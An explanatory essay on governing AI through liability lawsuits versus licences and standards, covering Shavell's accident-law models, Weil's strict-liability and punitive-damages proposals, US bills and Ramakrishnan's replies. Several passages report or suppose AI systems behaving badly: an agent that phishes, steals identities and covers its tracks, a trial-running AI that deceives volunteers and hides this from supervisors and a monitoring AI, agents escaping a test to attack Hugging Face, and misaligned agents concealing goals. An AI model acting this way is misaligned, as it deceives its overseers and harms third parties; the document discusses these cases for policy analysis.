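# Governing AI through lawsuits or through prior rules: who can afford to take part

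## What it means to govern AI through courts or through prior rules

Governments have two broad ways of controlling the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do. One is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm already done, which injured people enforce through the courts. The other is prior rules, which impose duties before any harm occurs, such as licences, technical standards, audits and reporting requirements. Licensing is the strictest of these, because a company may not begin an activity until an authority has approved it. Most countries already apply both systems to cars, medicines and factories, and much of the dispute over AI is about how much to rely on each.

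Taking part in either system costs money, and different people pay in each. Four groups have the most at stake. Frontier labs train the most capable general-purpose models. Open-weight developers publish a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run and change it. Small creators are people and small businesses that earn their living from writing, music, art or similar work. Civil society means injured users and the organisations that act for them.

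As of December 2026, the United States has many lawsuits over AI and a few state laws that impose duties on the largest developers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes suits against chatbot companies, including OpenAI, over teenage suicide and self-harm. It also describes laws in California and New York that require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

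### One injury under both systems

Suppose a woman asks a health chatbot whether she can take an over-the-counter painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets, and it says yes. The combination damages her kidneys, and medical bills and lost wages cost her $500,000. A small firm runs the chatbot on a model that someone else trained. If a frontier lab trained it, the lab has money, sells access over the internet and can change how the model behaves. If an open-weight developer trained it, the firm downloaded a copy, and the developer may never have heard of the firm. The training text included guides by a freelance medical writer who wasn't paid, so a small creator also has a complaint about copying.

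Under liability, nothing happens until the woman or a lawyer acts. She must show that the defendant caused her harm, and what else she must show depends on the rule. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping a test for dangerous drug combinations that a careful firm would have run. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took reasonable care. Product liability makes the makers and sellers of a defective product pay for the resulting harm, so the parties argue about the product's design, manufacture or warnings. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), negligence is the dominant rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

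Strict liability and negligence can both make a company careful. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident costs 100 and has a 15% probability if the company takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%; high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. The cost of care plus the expected loss is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so moderate care is best for society. A strictly liable company pays this total, so it chooses moderate care. Under negligence, the company also chooses moderate care if courts treat it as reasonable, because it then spends 3 and owes nothing.

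The rules differ in who bears the remaining expected loss of 10. Under strict liability the company bears it. Because the victim bears it under negligence, the company then has too little reason to limit how widely it offers the product. A court applying negligence must also work out what reasonable care would have been. For an AI model, that requires evidence about training and testing, most of which is in the developer's files.

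Prior rules would apply before the chatbot's release. The developer might have to test it for dangerous medical answers, document the results and give an auditor access. If the rules work, neither the woman nor anyone else sees the wrong answer. If they fail, an official may fine the company, but the fine ordinarily goes to the state. The woman can recover money only through an ordinary liability suit or, if the statute lets individuals sue over its breach (a private right of action), through a suit under the statute.

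Curl and Rozenshtein note that developers bear the initial cost of complying with prior rules and typically pass it on to consumers, while under liability, victims bear the harm until they are compensated. They expect liability to work worst for people who can't afford a lawyer and for groups whose members each lose little. They also point out that prior rules require lawmakers to predict the harm, which is hard for a technology with so many uses, and that a bad prediction produces a rule that is too broad.

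### What a lawsuit costs, stage by stage

Under the American rule, each side pays its own legal costs, win or lose. Few injured people can pay a lawyer by the hour, so their lawyers work for a contingency fee, which is a share of the money won, or nothing if the client loses. The lawyers usually advance the expenses as well. The woman's lawyer is therefore financing her side of the case.

The suit starts with a complaint, which sets out the facts and legal claims. The court's filing fee is a few hundred dollars, and the lawyer's time costs much more. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, put the cost of starting a suit at $5,000, assuming 20 hours at $250 an hour, roughly a law-firm partner's average rate in 2001. Even a person certain to win will not sue over a smaller loss.

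The defendant usually replies with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the law provides no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. Questions such as whether a chatbot is a product would come up at this stage. Both sides pay for little besides legal argument, so this is the defendant's cheapest way to end the case.

If the motion fails, discovery begins, and each side must hand over documents and testimony. The side that receives a request generally pays to comply with it. The woman has some medical records to copy, while a frontier lab may have to search years of test logs and internal messages. An open-weight developer may face a similar request without a legal department to handle it. Shavell points out that this makes discovery useful as a threat, apart from the information it produces.

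Each side then pays its own experts, in this case a kidney specialist, a pharmacologist and someone who can explain how the model was likely to behave. Equally convincing reports on opposite sides cancel out, but neither side can safely go without one. A trial adds to the lawyers' bills, while the public pays for the judge and the courtroom. The loser can appeal, which may add a year or more and means further costs for both sides. The woman's lawyer earns nothing in the meantime. A defendant who appeals usually has to post a bond to delay collection of the judgment.

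The parties can settle at any point, as they did in about 98% of cases when Shavell wrote. Settling saves the cost of the remaining stages. It can also keep the facts private, and a firm with a defective product may pay extra for that. Other users of the chatbot would then learn nothing from the woman's case.

Most European countries make the loser pay all or much of the winner's legal costs. Shavell's figures show how that changes who sues. Suppose a claim for $100,000 has a 70% chance of success and each side would spend $80,000. Under the American rule, the plaintiff would not sue, because the expected gain of $70,000 is less than the $80,000 cost. If the loser pays, the plaintiff's expected legal bill falls to 30% of $160,000, or $48,000, so suing is worthwhile. Weak claims, by contrast, become less attractive. The rule also raises the stakes for everyone. This plaintiff would either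 gain $100,000 or lose $160,000, a risk that most households could not absorb, though a company could.

### When a lawyer takes a case and when a defendant settles

Two inequalities explain a great deal about who can use the courts. Let p be the chance of winning, D the damages and c the cost to the plaintiff's lawyer of pursuing the case. On a one-third contingency fee, the lawyer takes the case only if

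(p × D) / 3 > c.

In words, a third of the damages, discounted by the risk of losing, must exceed what the lawyer expects to spend. The defendant's condition concerns the settlement sum S and its own legal costs, d. It gains by settling whenever

S < d + p × D.

Settling is worthwhile for a defendant if the payment is less than the cost of defending the case plus the damages the defendant expects to pay on average.

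Suppose the woman has a 40% chance of winning her $500,000, and her lawyer expects to spend $90,000. The claim is worth $200,000 on average, more than twice its cost, but the lawyer's third is only about $67,000, so the lawyer declines. At these odds and costs, no lawyer would accept a claim below $675,000. Shavell explains that a contingency lawyer bears all of the cost and receives only a fraction of the gain, which also tempts the lawyer to settle too early.

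If defending the case would cost the firm $250,000, it would gain from any settlement below $450,000, which is almost the whole of her loss. But if no lawyer will pursue the case, the firm need not offer anything. Her bargaining position therefore depends on the lawyer's inequality, even though the firm's inequality sets the most it could rationally pay. An expected early settlement can make the case worth taking by lowering c, provided the firm believes the lawyer would go to trial or is unsure.

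Each side uses its own estimate of p, the plaintiff's chance of winning, and disagreement about it sends cases to trial. In Shavell's example, a plaintiff who expects a 70% chance of winning $100,000 and trial costs of $20,000 will accept no less than $50,000. A defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at 50% and expects to spend $25,000 on a trial will pay up to $75,000, so the two can settle. If the defendant puts the chance at only 20%, it will pay no more than $45,000, which is less than the plaintiff will accept, and the case goes to trial.

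The defendant's inequality implies that settling a groundless claim can cost less than defeating it, which is a problem for anyone with a small budget. Shavell describes a groundless claim that costs 10 to file and would win 100 if the defendant ignored it. The defendant can defeat the claim by spending 30, so settling for 25 is cheaper. Lawyers call this a nuisance settlement. The tactic works only where suing is cheap and defending is expensive, and Shavell notes that this is not true of many kinds of case.

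Several legal devices change the lawyer's inequality. Punitive damages, which courts add to the victim's loss to punish and deter, raise D. Statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation, spare the plaintiff the expense of proving a loss. A class action combines many similar claims in one suit. If a thousand users each lost $2,000 and the odds of winning are 40%, a lawyer's one-third fee has an expected value of about $267 for a single claim, which no lawyer would take, but about $267,000 for all the claims together.

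### Shavell's four factors

The standard comparison of the two systems is Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, 1984), which rests on four considerations.

*Knowledge of the risk.* Liability lets the company decide how much care to take, and the company usually understands its own activity best. A regulator that knows less has to set cruder rules. Sometimes, though, the regulator knows more. For example, an authority that collected incident reports from every developer could notice a pattern in drug advice that no single firm would see.

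A defendant that cannot pay the damages a court might award is judgment-proof, and the threat of a suit deters it only weakly. The small firm behind the chatbot may well be judgment-proof, and so may a volunteer who publishes a model. Even a large company is judgment-proof if its product can cause a loss greater than its assets.

*Chance of being sued.* Some injurers never face a claim because their victims cannot trace the harm to its source, or because the harm is spread too thinly among them to justify a suit. The lawyer's inequality implies that others also escape, because their victims know who hurt them but cannot find a lawyer to take the case.

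*Administrative cost.* The liability system costs money only after harm has occurred, which is an advantage when accidents are rare. But estimates that Shavell collected in 2005 suggest that it then uses up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Regulators and companies spend money on prior rules whether or not anything goes wrong, though checking compliance with a simple rule can be cheap.

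On these grounds Shavell concluded that liability suits the ordinary run of accidents, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraint. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts part of the argument into mathematics. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, r(x). If an accident does harm h, society wants the company to minimise x + r(x) × h. A company with assets y, whose victims sue with probability q, instead minimises

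x + r(x) × q × min(h, y).

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. A developer worth $1 million that has a 50% chance of being sued will treat a $10 million harm as a $500,000 one. A regulator avoids that problem, but in the model it cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard suited to the average. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

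In the model, using both systems is therefore better in most cases where the threat of suit is imperfect. The legal standard can then be lower than it would be on its own, because the prospect of damages leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than it requires. If q or y is very small, liability adds nothing and only the standard reduces the risk. These results describe idealised, calculating companies and supply no figures for AI, but they show what one would need to measure, above all how often injured people sue.

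### Efficiency and power

Shavell asks which system produces the lowest total cost of accidents and of preventing them. He acknowledges that his measure of welfare usually gives no weight to how well-being is distributed, because he thinks taxes and transfers can correct an unfair result more directly. He accepts that the choice of legal rule might matter for distribution if governments do not make that correction.

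That is a fair answer about money but a weaker one about power, because a tax refund can't enable the injured woman to make a lab open its files or give an open-weight developer a voice in writing a technical standard. Two systems might produce the same number of kidney injuries at the same total cost and still differ on these points. In one, a private person with a willing lawyer can force disclosure, while in the other officials have that power, and companies with compliance staff are better placed to influence what the officials require.

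Control over evidence matters both in lawsuits and under prior rules. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that decides how far outsiders can audit its system and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer has built the system into its work, so switching is costly. The vendor meets the visible requirement and does no more. In the worked example, the probability of harm starts at 0.6. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor's efforts reduce it only to 0.37. Lower switching costs bring it to 0.27, and adding strong audit rights brings it to zero. The inputs are illustrative, so only the direction of these changes carries over to real vendors.

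Burnat and Davidson also find that liability tied to outcomes still works when outsiders cannot inspect the system, because the vendor pays when an injury occurs. That is an advantage, but their model assumes the vendor faces liability. In an American court, someone has to sue first, and the plaintiff may need the vendor's own records to prove what caused the injury.

The two systems are also less distinct in practice than in theory. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter from the US National Academy of Engineering (1994), observes that judges in mass injury cases had turned their courts into small regulatory agencies, with institutions to administer the outcome. Remedies for the problems Shavell identifies can also affect who is able to take part. A government could deal with judgment-proof developers by requiring a minimum level of assets before anyone may release a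 model. Shavell calls such requirements a blunt instrument because they shut out some people whose work would do more good than harm. Volunteers who publish models would be among the first excluded, while the rule would hardly affect frontier labs.

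## The case for making liability the main control on AI

In Shavell's model, liability deters too little when injurers cannot pay or are seldom sued, so he would add prior rules. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, sees similar weaknesses but proposes fixing liability itself. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, should be the main way to govern AI, with regulation and subsidies covering what it cannot. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see lawsuits mainly as a stopgap until regulators are ready.

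### Why Weil wants developers to pay

A company that trains a powerful model keeps the revenue, but if the model helps a terrorist build a bioweapon, most of the loss falls on people who never bought anything from the company. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay it.

Governments could do that with a tax, and Weil thinks a tax suits climate change because a tonne of carbon dioxide adds a roughly known amount of harm, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular polluter. He thinks the reverse is true of AI. Nobody can say how much danger one training decision adds, but when an AI system injures someone, a court can often trace the injury to the system and the company behind it.

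Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that people who aren't customers of an AI company need the law's help more than its customers do. Customers who distrust a chatbot can put some pressure on its developer by switching to a competitor, but a person whose identity is stolen by an AI agent was never a customer and can't do this.

He also argues that disagreement about AI is a reason to prefer liability. Legislators who can't agree whether the technology threatens human survival will not agree how strict a licence should be. They could still agree that developers should pay for the harm they cause, since developers will owe little if the sceptics are right.

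### Strict liability

Weil's framework consists of strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's notice of a talk he gave at Harvard.

Courts already apply strict liability to a few especially dangerous activities, such as keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes adding frontier AI to the list.

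Weil objects to negligence because courts ask narrow questions. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a lab used established safety techniques and not whether it should have built that kind of system. But no established technique makes a highly capable system reliably safe, so a lab could satisfy the court and still impose a large risk. It would also have little reason to look for better techniques, whereas under strict liability a better technique would save it money.

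Strict liability would also make a suit cheaper for the woman whose chatbot endorsed a dangerous drug combination, because she would not need to prove what a careful developer would have tested.

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, is a narrower version. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and covers its tracks. The user did nothing wrong and could not have known the agent would do this. Under existing law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take, and there may not be one. Under the bill, they would need to prove only that the conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any firm that adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable.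 For torts that depend on a state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had whatever mental state the court would infer in a person who acted the same way, and the developer could try to rebut that presumption.

### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

The threat of damages cannot deter a company from risking a harm too large for it to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of this kind. Since nobody could collect damages afterwards, he proposes that courts award them earlier, in smaller cases ("warning shots") that show a catastrophe was possible.

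His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, and the developer can afford to pay the $10 million total. But the system has shown that it will deceive its overseers, and in another setting it might have caused far more harm.

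If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Weil would divide that sum among the 100 plaintiffs, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* supplies the general terms: that post calls the expected harm from the catastrophic risk N and the total expected compensation C_T. If L is one plaintiff's own loss, that plaintiff's punitive award is

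N × (L / C_T).

Here that is $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million), or $20 million. Halving the injuries but not the catastrophic risk would leave the developer's total punitive bill at $2 billion, while halving the catastrophic risk would cut it to $1 billion. The formula therefore gives developers a financial reason to reduce the risk that ordinary damages don't cover.

It would also change the lawyer's calculation. With a 40% chance of winning and a one-third fee, a claim for $100,000 is worth about $13,000 to a lawyer, far less than a case costs to run. If the claim rises to $20.1 million, it is worth about $2.7 million. But few injured people would benefit. A chatbot's wrong answer about painkillers shows little about whether it could cause a catastrophe, so the woman's lawyer would still base the calculation on her $500,000.

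The total also depends on how many victims sue. If C_T counts every injury and only half of the trial participants go to court, the developer pays $1 billion for a $2 billion risk. A court could correct for this by counting only the compensation it expects victims to claim, but it would then have to estimate that amount too.

Weil acknowledges two legal obstacles. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. Courts also resist awards that are many times the compensation, and the award in his example is 200 times the compensation. He replies that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation deters too weakly, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. The second obstacle looks harder to remove. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court relied on the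 constitutional guarantee of due process and said that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be valid. A statute that set out the formula might persuade judges to accept a higher multiple, but they would not be bound to.

### Insurance that grows with capability

The third part deals with developers who ignore the threat of a lawsuit or could not pay damages. Weil would have legislatures require liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or its investors to set aside enough capital, could not deploy the model. The developer would pay for the risk from the day of release, and a more cautious company, the insurer, would have a say in whether to release the model.

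Weil contrasts this with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what nuclear operators could owe after an accident and required them to insure up to that limit, leaving the public to bear any further losses. That arrangement may suit reactors, he says, because engineers know how to make them safe and regulators can write the rules down. Nobody can yet do the same for arbitrarily capable AI, so he wants developers and their insurers to cover the largest losses as well.

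### What liability would cost small developers

In its basic form, liability requires nothing of a developer until someone is hurt. A student who publishes a small model needs no licence and hires no auditor. The upfront cost of prior rules is hardest on the smallest companies. A $500,000 audit would take half the revenue of a firm earning $1 million, but only 0.005% of the revenue of a lab earning $10 billion. If developers instead paid for harm averaging one cent per user, a developer with 10,000 users would expect to pay $100, and a lab with 500 million users $5 million.

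Legal fees don't shrink in the same way. A groundless suit that costs $250,000 to defend could put the smaller developer out of business, even if its model never hurt anyone. The claim that cost follows harm is therefore true of damages but much less true of litigation.

Supporters also like that courts already exist, so nobody has to create an agency that the industry might come to dominate. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, complained that AI executives say they would love regulation "except that they want to write all the regulations" (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). An industry will find it harder to win over a jury that meets once than an agency it deals with every week, although it can still lobby the legislature that writes the liability rules.

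Weil makes a related argument in reply to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who fears that differing state liability rules would burden smaller developers. Strict liability, Weil argues, contains no compliance requirements that could differ between states, so a developer has the same incentive everywhere to make its system safe enough to justify the damages it might owe.

Under an insurance requirement, a developer does need permission before release, but from a private insurer instead of an official. Weil concedes that the idea is "a bit of a hybrid". The student with a small model would be exempt because the duty to insure rises with dangerous capability. An open-weight developer close to the frontier would need insurance, and an insurer would have reason to charge it more than a lab that can monitor its users and withdraw a faulty model.

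### Courts as a way in for people without influence

Advocates for injured users care more about who gets a hearing than about efficient incentives. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* recounts the September 2025 Senate testimony of parents whose children died after chatbots manipulated and abused them. The group, which campaigns for safer technology, wants companies to be legally responsible. Legislators may listen to such parents and then do nothing, but a judge who receives a complaint has to rule on it. With federal AI legislation moving slowly, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identified lawsuits as one of the main ways to get redress in the near term.

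The other half of the argument is that discovery can force a developer to hand over training data, design choices and test results that almost nobody else can see. Congress has a similar power but uses it less readily. A committee must first agree to issue a subpoena, whereas a single plaintiff whose case survives a motion to dismiss can demand files and testimony. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley said he had invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to his September hearing and that Altman had declined; OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

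That is an advantage over writing to a senator, but only for people who can find a lawyer. A private settlement can still keep the documents from the public.

### The bills that would write liability into law

Weil does not want to wait for judges, because companies adjust their behaviour to the liability they expect, and court decisions may come too slowly to make the rules clear. Several proposals would put parts of his view into statute, but all are more modest than his framework.

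Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when one causes harm. Hawley argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* that parents can sue the maker of a toy car that injures their child and should be able to sue an AI company too. The bill covers AI systems generally. It applies to both developers and deployers, the businesses that put AI systems into use, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Leake & Andersson. The federal government, state attorneys general and injured people could sue under it, and it would displace state law only where the two conflict. A year after its introduction, it had not become law.

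The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, published in July 2026, is a template for state legislatures and has no force until one enacts it. It would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The bill would cover a developer that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in a training run, a scale only large companies reach. It would also cover a developer that controls a model that can work in at least two areas of human thought and could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption to infrastructure if it ran without meaningful human control. A capable general-purpose model might meet the second test with far less computing, so the bill could reach well beyond the largest labs.

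Everyone whose conduct was a direct legal cause of the harm, from the developer to the firm that deployed the model, would be jointly and severally liable. The injured woman could therefore collect her whole award from whichever defendant had money, and that defendant could then seek contributions from the others. If the developer were a volunteer with no assets, the small chatbot firm might have to pay the whole award. The bill does give such firms some protection, because courts would have to treat as void the contract clauses that developers often use to shift liability onto businesses that buy access to their models.

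The bill is severe for open-weight developers. A developer can escape liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. But routine fine-tuning (further training on new examples) does not count, and neither does any change the developer should have known its release would enable. Developers already know that users remove safety training from published models, so the defence would seldom succeed.

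The bill also addresses plaintiffs' difficulty in getting evidence. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and if they failed to produce them, a court could assume that the missing records were unfavourable to them. Courts would still ask whether the model was defective under existing state law, rather than holding developers strictly liable for all harm, but they would also consider factors such as testing and whether humans could intervene. The bill does not require insurance or provide for catastrophe damages.

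The third proposal came after OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. On 1 October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal law against hacking. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes its terms. Operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the bill had been introduced, while LaCasse reported only plans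 to introduce it.

At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, came closer to Weil's position. He recommended strict liability when an AI cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury, and a private right of action for consumers' losses. He also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

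These proposals face resistance within Hawley's own party. Most Republicans on his subcommittee stressed competition with China, and the White House had just announced voluntary safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Hawley doesn't rely on liability alone. In the same week as the AI LEAD Act, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a licensing bill. Reason (2025) reported that it would require developers of advanced AI to get the Energy Department's approval before deployment.

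### When no warning comes

Weil acknowledges the main weakness of his punitive damages proposal, which is that it works only if dangerous systems cause smaller, compensable harms first. Suppose a system has an expected catastrophe cost of $2 billion but only a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a lawsuit beforehand. For the developer to expect to pay $2 billion, the court would have to award $200 billion in that lawsuit. Few companies could pay that much, which is the problem punitive damages were meant to solve.

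The events of 2026 give him some support. According to Roll Call, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their frontier models hacked outside systems, including government websites. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators at the same hearing that highly capable but misaligned agents could hide their goals and actions to avoid being caught. If he is right, the most dangerous systems may give the fewest warnings. Companies might also hide the incidents they do see.

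A critic raised a subtler problem in the discussion of Weil's online summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The prospect of huge awards gives companies a strong reason to eliminate small incidents, which they might do without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil agreed that this could happen. His answer is to have the formula give heavy weight to "elasticity", the extent to which the measures that would best have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. In the clinical trial, stopping the system from deceiving volunteers might well make it less deceptive elsewhere, so the award should be high. A patch that corrects one drug interaction would not reduce the larger risk.

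This answers part of the criticism. Under the formula, a developer that reduces small injuries but not the catastrophic risk already saves nothing on punitive damages. But if it eliminates the small injuries altogether, there is no injured plaintiff to sue, and so no award to weight by elasticity.

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, also describes problems that better damages could not fix. Safety research is a public good. If one lab discovers how to detect deception in its models, its rivals can use the idea for free, so every lab invests too little. He recommends prizes and subsidies to encourage it. Election interference and misinformation rarely give anyone grounds to sue. Governments are often immune from suit, and a foreign developer with no assets in the country can ignore a judgment.

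Weil wants liability to be the main control on AI, but he accepts that some direct regulation of open-weight models may be warranted, because liability would not reach every harm that releasing them could cause. If a terrorist used a modified version of a published model to build a bioweapon, he thinks the model's developer could plausibly be liable. But if the release helped rival labs catch up, and the leading lab then hurried out an unsafe product, no court would trace that harm back to the release.

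### Can a jury price a catastrophe?

Weil's formula depends on a probability that nobody can observe, and honest experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of 100. In the clinical trial case, a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that put it at 2% would award $20 billion.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk rests on an estimate of that risk, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be. The jury also has better information than a regulator who must decide before release, because it decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way. Experts for each side can explain the evidence, as they do in other technical cases, and Weil has encouraged AI safety researchers to develop better ways to estimate the risk.

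The point about timing is persuasive. The comparison with regulators is less persuasive, because a regulator can require a test or refuse a licence without putting an exact figure on the danger, while a jury must name a sum. The formula also weakens Weil's claim that liability can work while people disagree about the risk. The claim holds for compensation for an injury that has already happened, but to set a punitive award the court has to consider the whole disagreement.

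Estimating the risk would take money and access to the model. The developer has both, along with its own test results. A plaintiff would need an expert who could examine the system and a judge willing to order the developer to allow it. These cases would therefore be among the most expensive to bring, even if the possible award attracted lawyers.

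## The case for licences, standards and other prior rules

To show how dangerous a model is, a plaintiff has to get the evidence from its developer after an injury. Supporters of prior rules would require the developer to gather that evidence before release and show it to someone independent. Their most detailed argument comes from Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of the three people Weil was replying to.

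### Tort law as a gap-filler

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, saw lawsuits as a supplement to regulation. The United States had almost no rules for frontier AI at the time, and they thought lawsuits could fill the gap until Congress acted, then reinforce the rules afterwards. If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation.

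Some of their reasons are also Shavell's, such as that a company may cause more harm than it can pay for. Others are more specific to AI or to American courts. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. A suit can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most good claims settle first, so judges get few chances to clarify the law. Liability also leaves each company to estimate its own risk, so the companies that release the most may be those that most underestimate the danger. A rule would require the same precautions of all of them.

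They also see advantages in keeping lawsuits. A jury is harder for an industry to influence than a regulator, and it can judge a new technology before the rules are updated. The two systems can also help each other. Courts treat a breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a rule gives an injured person a clearer case. Obeying the rule counts in the company's favour but does not ordinarily protect it from a suit.

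Four months later Ramakrishnan moved further towards Weil's view in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He argued that detailed regulation might be premature because people understood AI safety poorly and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), he explains that he no longer thinks so because such capabilities have begun to appear, while people still understand AI safety poorly. Elsewhere in the article he cites Anthropic's announcement that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

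Most of the article compares liability rules. It favours negligence over Weil's strict liability, partly because strict liability would discourage releases that benefit people who never pay the developer. It also argues that juries should be free to infer carelessness when a model behaves outrageously. But it concludes that no liability rule, however well judges or legislators design it, can be the main control on frontier AI.

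### Why a company might prefer not to know

Suppose the company that trained the health chatbot's model is deciding whether to test it for dangerous drug advice. A bad result would help the injured woman prove that the model could have caused her injury. It would also show that the company knew of the risk, which could expose it to punitive damages. If the company never runs the test, her lawyer will have no result to find.

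Ramakrishnan argues that companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and that the prospect of lawsuits gives them another. Lawyers know this pattern from litigation over toxic substances. Regulators in other industries counteract this because they can order carmakers to recall vehicles and chemical companies to test their products. AI developers face much less of this pressure. He thinks the problem is unusually serious for AI because the labs hold so much of the expertise. If they don't investigate whether a system could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, few others can.

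Strict liability would at best partly solve this problem, because juries would still award more against a company that had known about the danger. It would also give the company more reason to avoid creating evidence that its model caused the harm, since that evidence would become even more valuable to plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights (its parameters). If the developer sells access over the internet instead, it can keep logs that the victim of a cyberattack could use to trace the attack to the model. If it publishes the weights, it has no logs of what people do with their copies. Strict liability thus gives the developer a reason to publish even when publishing is riskier. Under negligence, it would at least have to worry that a jury would find that choice careless.

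Legislators could let courts assume that any records a developer fails to produce would have hurt its case, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill proposes. That would deter a company from destroying test results, but it would not deter the company from skipping the tests.

The argument rests on incentives and on experience with other products, and Ramakrishnan offers no measurement of labs testing less because of lawsuits. Some of the cases he cites count against the argument. When the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health. So testing can be a defence in a negligence case. The estate alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of safety evaluation into one week, the kind of claim that discovery can confirm or refute. The concealment argument is more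 convincing for dangers that have not yet injured anyone, because a lab that expects no suit has little to gain in court from having tested for them.

### Harm larger than the company

Ramakrishnan uses figures to show how much Shavell's point about judgment-proof companies could matter for AI. In his example, a developer has assets of $5 billion and faces a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. It can reduce that chance by adopting one of three safety regimes. The last two columns below follow from his figures, assuming the developer is strictly liable and can lose no more than its assets.

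| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus developer's expected loss | Cost plus society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

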